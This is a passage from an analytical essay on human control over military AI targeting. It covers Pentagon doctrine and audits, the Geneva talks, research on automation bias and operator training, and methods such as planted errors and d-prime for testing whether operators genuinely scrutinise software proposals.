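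Written guidance also has little effect if nobody is available to apply it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects and published the results in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But forces usually learn how operators behave with a system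 only after it is in use, so uncertainty about monitoring is a bad sign at any stage.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to attack. It did not publish the new version, but Bloomberg News reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

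In Sharkey's terms, this is a move from the first three levels of control towards the veto or beyond it. The doctrine describes the change as a possible future but does not order it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation cannot replace human thinking. The document also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. These warnings are sound, but they put the burden on the commander, who remains responsible whatever tools the staff use. Even a commander who takes them seriously may have no way of knowing whether the staff rely on the software too much.

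The doctrine suggests that AI could check collected data by comparing data from several platforms. Targeting experts told Bloomberg they hope software might also compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. This second check could have caught the Minab error if the public map showed the school. Comparing several military sources would have helped only if at least one was more recent than the database.

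### Geneva and London

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. In November 2026, a conference of its members gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and in a General Assembly committee the month before the conference, 163 states had backed negotiations. Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the decision a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding text.

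The experts' formula of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" allows the requirement to differ for an incoming missile and a parked truck. Amoroso and Tamburrini also argue that the requirement should vary, but they specify the level of control each context calls for. Without such a list, each state can decide for itself what is appropriate, much as the Pentagon does under its directive.

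In 2023 the United States launched a voluntary declaration on military AI that names automation bias. States that endorse it undertake to train people who use such systems, or approve their use, so that they understand the systems' limits and are less prone to the bias. The experiments by Rovira and by Wright suggest that designers need a similar duty too, because the form of the advice changed how often people accepted errors.

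British rules come closer to imposing one. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One principle requires that the relevant people appropriately understand a system and its outputs, and that designers explicitly provide for this understanding. The directive covers AI across defence, including decision-support software as well as weapons. Someone must still decide what level of understanding is appropriate and how to tell whether an operator has reached it.

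Campaign groups want a stricter standard. A joint statement in Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states meet several conditions, one of which is that the speed and scale of operations stay within human cognitive capacities. A force could test this in an exercise by raising the number of targets per hour until operators began to accept many more wrong ones.

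### What trainers learned from Patriot

After the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) of the US Army Research Laboratory considered what crews needed to supervise such a system. *The Human Side of Automation* draws mainly on earlier research and reports no new experiment. They argue that automation often increases the need for training, because operators must know how to work with the machine and how to take over from it. Meanwhile, operators lose practice at the work they may have to take over.

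The first people to supervise an automated system often know the task from doing it by hand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge worried that industry was relying on the skills of these former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. Hawley and colleagues therefore favour training people to operate a system manually before they operate it in automated mode. For targeting software, a trainee might spend several weeks identifying vehicles in video before seeing the software's labels. The trainee would then have some basis for doubting a label, and would know how hard the task is for a person.

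These skills fade without use, so operators need regular simulator sessions. Crews also need to practise together, because crew members talk to one another less often when work is automated and may then coordinate badly in an emergency.

Operators also have to learn how reliable the software is, why it fails and which conditions make failure more likely. If they know that it confuses pipes with rockets in low evening light, for example, they know which labels to check and when. An overall accuracy figure of 95 percent alone would give them no reason to doubt one label more than another.

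Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody knows about, but trainers can still teach a response that does not depend on the particular fault, such as holding fire and seeking another source when a label conflicts with an aircraft's behaviour. Hawley and colleagues expect users to spend a period after delivery discovering what a system can really do, and they warn against simply using it as its developers intended. Someone then has to record those discoveries and pass them on to the next crew.

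Fourteen years later, for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues asked 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators which problems most endanger a mission. The soldiers ranked eight problems, with 8 points for the most harmful. Poor understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average of 6.9, followed by failing to combine critical information into a picture of the situation, at 5.6. Automation bias was second from the bottom, at 3.0.

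The soldiers may be right, or they may underestimate a bias that is hard to notice in oneself. The warrant officers who specialise in Patriot's technical and tactical use were more concerned about this bias than other soldiers were. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that people who know the system better may see the danger more clearly, but the groups were too small to test this. The two problems are also connected, since a person who does not know how the software classifies aircraft has few grounds for rejecting a classification.

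The interviews also show that experience can be spread unevenly across a force, with trainers averaging 13 years with Patriot and operators 2.9. When soldiers named the one skill that would help most, the most common answer was system knowledge, ahead of critical and adaptive thinking. Several wanted to be better at studying and remembering because they had so much technical material to read. A confusing interface adds to this reading, so designers can ease training by making the system easier to understand.

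### Warnings and experience of errors

The simplest training is to tell people about automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested training on the bias and the errors it causes in the same study that found no benefit from two-person crews. The training made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions from an automated aid, but no better at noticing problems that the aid failed to report. In targeting, such training might help an operator reject the mislabelled truck but not find a second truck that the software missed. Missed problems may be harder to catch because the operator has no specific instruction to doubt.

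Letting people experience an automated aid's errors seems to encourage them to check its output more than warning them does. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid fail during training, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses. They still did not always check everything, and the sample was small.

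Manzey and other colleagues later found that a failure of the aid affected people's behaviour more than a run of correct results did. Some participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had not checked all the relevant information. Others had looked at information that contradicted the aid but discounted it or failed to take it in. Training people to check more information will help only the first group.

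Raja Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The studies above found only partial reductions in the problem, which is compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". A force could reasonably use such training to supplement a better display, but it would be unwise to field a misleading display and expect training to compensate.

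How long the benefit lasts is largely unknown, because these experiments tested people soon after training and an operator may deploy months later. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which trust recovered slowly after automation failed, which suggests that one bad experience has some lasting effect. But an operator who then sees 500 correct recommendations has good reason to relax. As a hypothetical example, if training cut acceptance of wrong proposals from 40 to 20 percent and half of the benefit faded every three months, acceptance would be back at 35 percent after six months. A force that retested its operators every few weeks could measure how fast the benefit fades and schedule refresher training accordingly.

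Too many failures in training can also do harm, because operators learn to distrust the machine and may then reject correct warnings. If half the proposals in an exercise are wrong but only one in fifty is wrong in service, operators will learn to be too suspicious. Trainers can reduce this problem by explaining the difference in error rates and by including many sound proposals that look doubtful at first.

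### Practice under stress

Trainers can also expose people to pressure before combat. In the usual method, stress exposure training, trainees first learn how stress affects people, then learn ways of coping, and finally practise under gradually increasing pressure. In 1996, Saunders, Driskell and colleagues combined the results of 37 studies of a closely related method and found that it reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. In a later experiment by Driskell, Johnston and Salas, the benefit carried over to a new source of stress and to a new task. This is encouraging for armed forces, which cannot reproduce the exact pressures of a future battle.

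In a Dutch study of 27 police officers, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) had some of the officers practise shooting at an opponent who fired back with coloured soap cartridges, while the others practised without that threat. Afterwards, being shot at no longer reduced the first group's accuracy, and the improvement was still present four months later.

That experiment measured whether officers hit the target, but not whether they became better at judging when to shoot. Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans tested that judgment in *Persistence of threat-induced errors in police officers' shooting decisions* (2015), using videos of armed and unarmed suspects and the same kind of cannon as in their earlier work. Errors caused by the threat persisted despite practice. Pressure training may therefore help a frightened operator use a weapon faster and more precisely without making them much better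 at recognising a target they should leave alone. If so, moving operators away from danger, or giving the decision to someone who is not under fire, would protect civilians more than training the crew to withstand pressure.

### Why an approval proves little

Oliverio reported that witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not guarantee control. They were speaking at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives. The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes Steven Feldstein, who had criticised the time available for reviewing targets in Iran, and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

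Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring that humans make the decisions and "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to Lyngaas. Both claims could be true. A person may formally decide on every attack without ever changing what the software would have done. Approval records cannot show whether this is happening. The number of rejections cannot show it either, because operators may be rejecting the wrong proposals.

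A better test mixes wrong recommendations with sound ones and compares how often operators reject each kind. The table gives invented results for two crews who each review 80 sound recommendations and 20 wrong ones.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 15 of 20 (75%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Sound proposals rejected | 5 of 80 (6%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
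| Difference between the two rejection rates | 69 points | 0 points |
| Wrong attacks approved | 5 | 16 |

Both crews approve 80 percent of proposals, so an inspector who saw only that figure would rate them equally. But Crew B rejects sound and wrong proposals at the same rate, so it would do as well by choosing at random. The inspector could even take its 20 rejections as evidence of independent thought.

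The difference between the rejection rates is easy to understand, but it can change when a crew merely becomes more cautious. Psychologists therefore often use a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(R_w) − z(R_s)

R_w is the share of wrong proposals that the crew rejects, and R_s is the share of sound proposals it rejects. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Crew A's d′ is about 2.2 and Crew B's is 0. Under the usual assumptions, rejecting more proposals of both kinds leaves d′ unchanged, while getting better at telling good advice from bad raises it. A commander still needs to see both rejection rates, because the harm from each kind of error differs between a village and a ship under attack.

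Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. Crew A's result is compatible with a true rejection rate between about 51 and 91 percent. The test can therefore distinguish Crew A from Crew B, but not from a crew that would catch 60 percent of errors in the long run. Testers also need to know how each crew performs without the software. If Crew A would reject 90 percent of wrong targets without it, the software is worsening the crew's performance despite its good score.

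### Finding out what the decision depended on

A crew can score well by recognising familiar mistakes at a glance. That may be adequate for identifying vehicles, but the crew could fail when a new kind of mistake appears. Testers can change one detail of a case, show the new version to comparable operators, and see whether their answers differ. Removing the launching frame from the image of the truck should make operators less willing to approve the attack, while changing the truck's colour should make no difference.

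They can also change the recommendation while keeping the evidence the same. If operators approve 90 percent of a set of ambiguous trucks when the software recommends an attack and 40 percent when it recommends holding fire (again, invented figures), the recommendation has shifted their approval rate by 50 percentage points. Some shift is reasonable if the software adds reliable information, but it is hard to justify if the operators can see everything the software used and know that it often errs on such trucks.

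The choice of planted errors affects what a test can show. Wrong labels are the easiest to make, but a test should also include a correct label on a target whose circumstances have changed, a record that is years out of date, and a vehicle the software has missed. Operators who catch every wrong label may still fail to notice that a family has arrived at a correctly labelled target.

The error rate in a test matters too. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial displays of everyday objects for tools. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A test in which 20 of 100 proposals are wrong may therefore overestimate how well a crew catches errors when its software is wrong twice in 100. Testing at a realistic error rate would require far more cases, but a force could spread them over months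 of routine exercises.

Airports use this method during real work. Software inserts pictures of weapons into x-rays of passengers' bags, then tells the screener that the item was not real. Inserting false targets into live military operations is much more dangerous, because an operator who fails the test could approve an attack on a real place. A force could do this only if the system reliably blocked any attack on a planted target, and even then the test would distract operators from real targets. Using false targets in exercises is safer but less realistic.

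### Time, evidence and reasons

A system can also record how long operators spend on each case and what evidence they open. These records show when deliberation was impossible, as when someone approves 40 targets in a minute. They are much weaker evidence that deliberation occurred. An operator may leave a case open while answering a message, or take a long time only because the display is confusing. Experts may need less time than novices, so a rule that treated speed as carelessness would punish some of the best operators.

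Operators can open a file without understanding it, and some of Manzey's participants looked at contradictory information without using it. Operators who know that the system counts opened files can also click through them all. Differences in how closely they examine each case are harder to fake. An operator who is thinking about the evidence would normally examine doubtful cases more closely than clear ones, so equal time on every target suggests a routine. However, the operator's idea of which cases are doubtful may come from the software.

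Asking operators for their reasons afterwards has a different weakness, because people readily justify decisions they did not make. In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly swapped some of the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice. Most failed to notice the swap, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. An operator could likewise sincerely describe a careful comparison they never made.

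Interviewers can learn more from operators' stated reasons by comparing them with the records. If an operator says that the video from the second camera was decisive but the records show that they never opened it, the explanation is unreliable. The interviewer can also ask what would have changed the operator's mind, then include that change in a later test. An operator who said they would have stopped the attack if a car had been nearby should stop a similar attack when a car appears.

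Proportionality judgments are the hardest to test because there is no set of correct answers to score them against. A panel of experienced commanders and lawyers could judge the same cases independently, but they may disagree, and agreement would not prove them right. Testers can at least check for consistency. If doubling the expected civilian deaths never changes an operator's answer, even across cases where the military advantage is small, the operator is probably not weighing harm. Two operators can pass this test and still accept very different levels of civilian harm for the same military advantage, and the force then has to decide which of them should approve attacks.
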